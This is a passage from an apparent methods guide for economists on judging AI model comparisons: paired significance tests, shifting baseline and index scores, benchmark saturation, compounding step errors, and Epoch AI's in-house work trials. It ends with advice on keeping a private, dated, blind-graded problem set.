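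An exact test uses only the 12 tasks on which the models differ. If neither model were better, each of these tasks would be like a fair coin flip, and twelve flips can come out in 4,096 equally likely ways. The new model wins at least ten tasks in 79 of them, and the old model does in another 79. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 158/4,096, or about 0.04.

The second calculation is right because both models were tested on the same tasks. The formula for separate samples allows for the chance that the new model got an easier set, which couldn't have happened here. A hard task tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. The 88 tasks on which both models had the same outcome don't indicate which is better.

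Readers can't do this calculation from the two totals alone, so testers who publish only totals leave them with the weaker analysis. If the new model had solved 20 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 12 that the old one solved, the scores would still be 70 and 78, but the margin would be 11 points and the *p*-value about 0.2.

Pairing can't separate the model's effect from other changes between the two runs. If the new model also had a better scaffold, the scaffold might account for the entire gain, and the *p*-value would be just as small. The tasks also have to be reasonably independent. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Codex got every question about a paper wrong when it couldn't run the paper's code. If all ten newly solved tasks came from two papers whose code the new model managed to run, they should count as closer to two successes than ten.

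### Old scores that move

Readers of somebody else's comparison usually check the new model's score. The old model's score deserves at least as much attention.

Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The figures below are for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, 5:17 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
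| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 10 points to 20 in three hours because Fable 5.1's published score fell, while Astra's stayed the same. On another test, OpenAI raised the score for its own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said that the higher figure reflected a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. So not all the revisions favored the new model. But a company that publishes such a comparison chooses the settings for every model in it, and a reader who saw the page at 5:17 would have gotten a different impression of the gain.

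Scores on independent indexes can also change when the index is updated. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, reported scores of 61 for Astra and 66 for Fable 5.1. Within a week, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) pointed out that those scores came from an outdated version of the index, and that the current version had the two models tied at 53. By November, Astra scored 57, 5 points behind its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

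Comparing scores from different months can therefore be misleading. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, which looks like a slight decline for Anthropic. The same comparison would show GPT-6.2 Astra gaining about one point on its predecessor instead of five. Both scores have to come from the same version of the index.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Lee put Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October its score was 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 then scored 174, a gain of 10 points over the first figure but 8 over the second.

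Indexes also differ on whether there was a gain at all. GPT-6 Astra equalled its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's index in September, but scored 4 points higher on Epoch's. Lee's breakdown shows that the choice of tests matters, since Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Astra could therefore have been the best model available for an economist who proves theorems but not for one who maintains a large simulation.

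### Near the top of the scale

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, because a later model could be far better and score about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, and reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Close to this ceiling, failures are more informative than successes. The FrontierMath percentages fit a set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36 in the first snapshot. The scores differ by 10 points, but on these counts Fable 5.1 failed five problems and Astra failed one. An economist who has to find and repair the failures will care more about how many there are than about the gap in points. Similarly, moving from chatbot to agent in econometric coding added 13 points to an already high score but removed about four-fifths of the failures.

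Failure rates based on only a few failures are also unreliable. If the set does have 41 problems and each model tried each one once, Astra's single failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. Suppose Fable 5.1 also failed the problem that Astra failed, which is the most favourable case for Astra. In the first snapshot, there are then four problems that only Astra solved and none that only Fable solved, so a paired test gives a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. With the 5:17 figures, there are eight such problems and the *p*-value is 0.008, so the lead is statistically significant in those figures but not in the first snapshot.

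Improvements near the top of the scale also take many tasks to detect. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate, but with separate samples each model would need about 1,100 tasks for a difference of that size to be significant at the 5% level. Going from 70% to 78% takes about 230. Some of the last failures may also come from errors in the answer key. If 2% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every task correctly scores 98%, and one that scores 100% has probably memorised the wrong answers. The physicists who wrote the solutions for *TheoPhysEval* found errors in them only because they rechecked their work.

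Harder tasks give better models room to score higher again. Mantell and Stewart give an example from Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the easiest level, so a better model could hardly have scored higher there. At the hardest level, Astra won 17%, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, and the best human players win an estimated 85%. An economist could make an error-detection test harder in the same way. Any current agent will notice a missing file, so the test could instead use an instrument that affects wages directly as the error to find.

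### When steady progress looks sudden

A gradual improvement in a model can seem like a new ability to its user. Suppose an economist asks a model to estimate a training course's effect on wages, and the job has ten steps, from finding the wage records to calculating the standard errors. A mistake at any step spoils the estimate. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get only about 35% of jobs right (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it will get about 90% right (0.99¹⁰).

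When only 35% of jobs are free of mistakes, the economist goes back to doing the work by hand. At 90%, delegating it makes sense. Someone who tried the older model in January and the newer one in December would say that AI had learned to estimate treatment effects, even though the older model already got each step right nine times out of ten.

Longer jobs make the jump look bigger.

| Success per step | Ten-step job | Fifty-step job |
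|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never complete the fifty-step job, and someone who tested it only a few times might conclude that AI can't do the task.

In real work, a model can do better than this arithmetic suggests, because it can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. A scaffold that helped it catch and repair nine mistakes out of ten would raise the success rate per step from 90% to 99% without any change to the model. This works when a mistake produces an error message, but much less well when the mistake gives no visible sign.

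According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models had trouble finishing the game Slay the Spire at first, but six months later they won more than nine in ten runs at the easiest level. A run consists of a long series of choices, so fairly small improvements in each choice could have produced the jump. The models may also have started playing differently, and a win rate can't distinguish between these explanations. To find out, testers would have to score the steps as well as the result. For an economics project, that means checking the merged data file and the sample before looking at the coefficient.

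### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff tested six models on 11 tasks from their own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

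Epoch staff graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. They describe 65% as a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. The missing 35% may also be the hard part. Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

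While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An economist who treats missing wages as evidence of low pay makes the same error, and nothing in the code would reveal it.

In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index. A model can therefore rank first on an index without doing work that is good enough to use.

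The October results also differed from the index, which put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead of Fable 5.1. The two models were about level on Epoch's tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a 99% probability that Astra was the more capable model. That probability is about general capability as the benchmarks measure it. It accounts for noise in the benchmark scores, but not for the possibility that an economist's work, or Epoch's, requires something the benchmarks don't test.

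An index has to rely largely on tasks that are easy to grade, and a lead on those may not carry over to work that takes judgement. So a large lead on an index is decent evidence that a new model is generally better, but weaker evidence that it is better at a particular job. An average can also hide tasks on which the new model is worse. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared Fable 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5 and found large gains on some benchmarks, minimal gains on others, and a few benchmarks on which Opus still led. Mowshowitz kept using Opus for editing because it was better at that task.

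The October tie is also imprecise. If the difference between the two models varied across the 11 tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points. With so few tasks, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so one model could be well ahead of the other on work of this kind. Rankings also depend on the type of task. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general index, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design.

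A comparison across rounds should use only the tasks that appeared in both. Subtracting October's 65% from a later round's score would not accurately measure the gain between model generations. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and removing tasks for this reason makes the set harder. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks, with full marks on one of them, dropping that task lowers its average to 61.5%. The rise in reproduction rates since 2024 has the same problem on a larger scale.

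### A report that an economist can repeat

Expert users tend to choose a fresh challenge for each new model. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had early access to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5 "a very real leap" and showed a social science paper, a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut and several games it had made. In November, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) began by asking the new model for the most impressive thing it could make. These are good ways to find out what a model can do, but Fable 5 was never given the November request, so nobody can tell how much of the result it could already have produced.

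*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026) comes closer to a repeatable test. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his own work, named the models, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task. In one, Claude Code had to rebuild the website for an economic model of automation with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. All three attempts failed, and Ho published dated forecasts, including a 10% chance that AI would succeed with the website on the first try by the end of 2026. Others can now rerun the same tasks to check his forecasts.

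An economist could go further by keeping a private set of perhaps 30 problems, each dated when it was written. Good sources are unpublished proofs, estimation code with a known bug and data from unfinished projects. The economist writes down the answer or the marking criteria before any model sees the problem, since it is easy to be generous to a fluent answer afterwards. Some of the proofs should be correct, so that a model loses marks for reporting errors that aren't there. Some of the problems should be too hard for any current model, because otherwise models will reach the maximum score within a generation or two. The set has to stay off the web, and the economist should use an account whose conversations don't go into training data.

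The economist logs every attempt, including those that crash or are abandoned out of boredom. Each entry records the date, the exact model and effort setting, the scaffold, whether search was on, the time and cost, and any hints. The easiest rule is to allow no hints. If the work requires some conversation, the economist can write a fixed series of hints in advance and record how many each model needed.

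When a new model arrives, the economist should rerun the old one on the same problems. The old model's earlier results came from older software and a less practised user, so they are not a fair baseline. Companies withdraw old models, however, so it is worth saving full answers as well as grades. If the old model is no longer available, the economist can at least grade its saved answers alongside the new ones, although the two sets will have come from different scaffolds.

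A colleague removes the model names, shuffles the old and new answers together and returns them for grading. Mixing the generations matters even if the same person graded the old answers at the time, because a grader's standards drift, and an answer that looked brilliant in 2024 may now look ordinary. Graders can sometimes recognize a model by its style, so the grading won't be perfectly blind. Having a second person grade a third of the answers would show how much the results depend on the first grader.

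The results fit in a table like the one for the 100 tasks. A small set can only detect large gains. If the new model fails nothing that the old one solved, it must solve at least six additional problems to reach the 5% level, since five give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, and six give 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If it fails one problem that the old model solved, it must solve at least eight additional ones. An economist whose new model solves three more problems out of 30 has a reason to keep testing, and several economists with their own sets could pool their tables.
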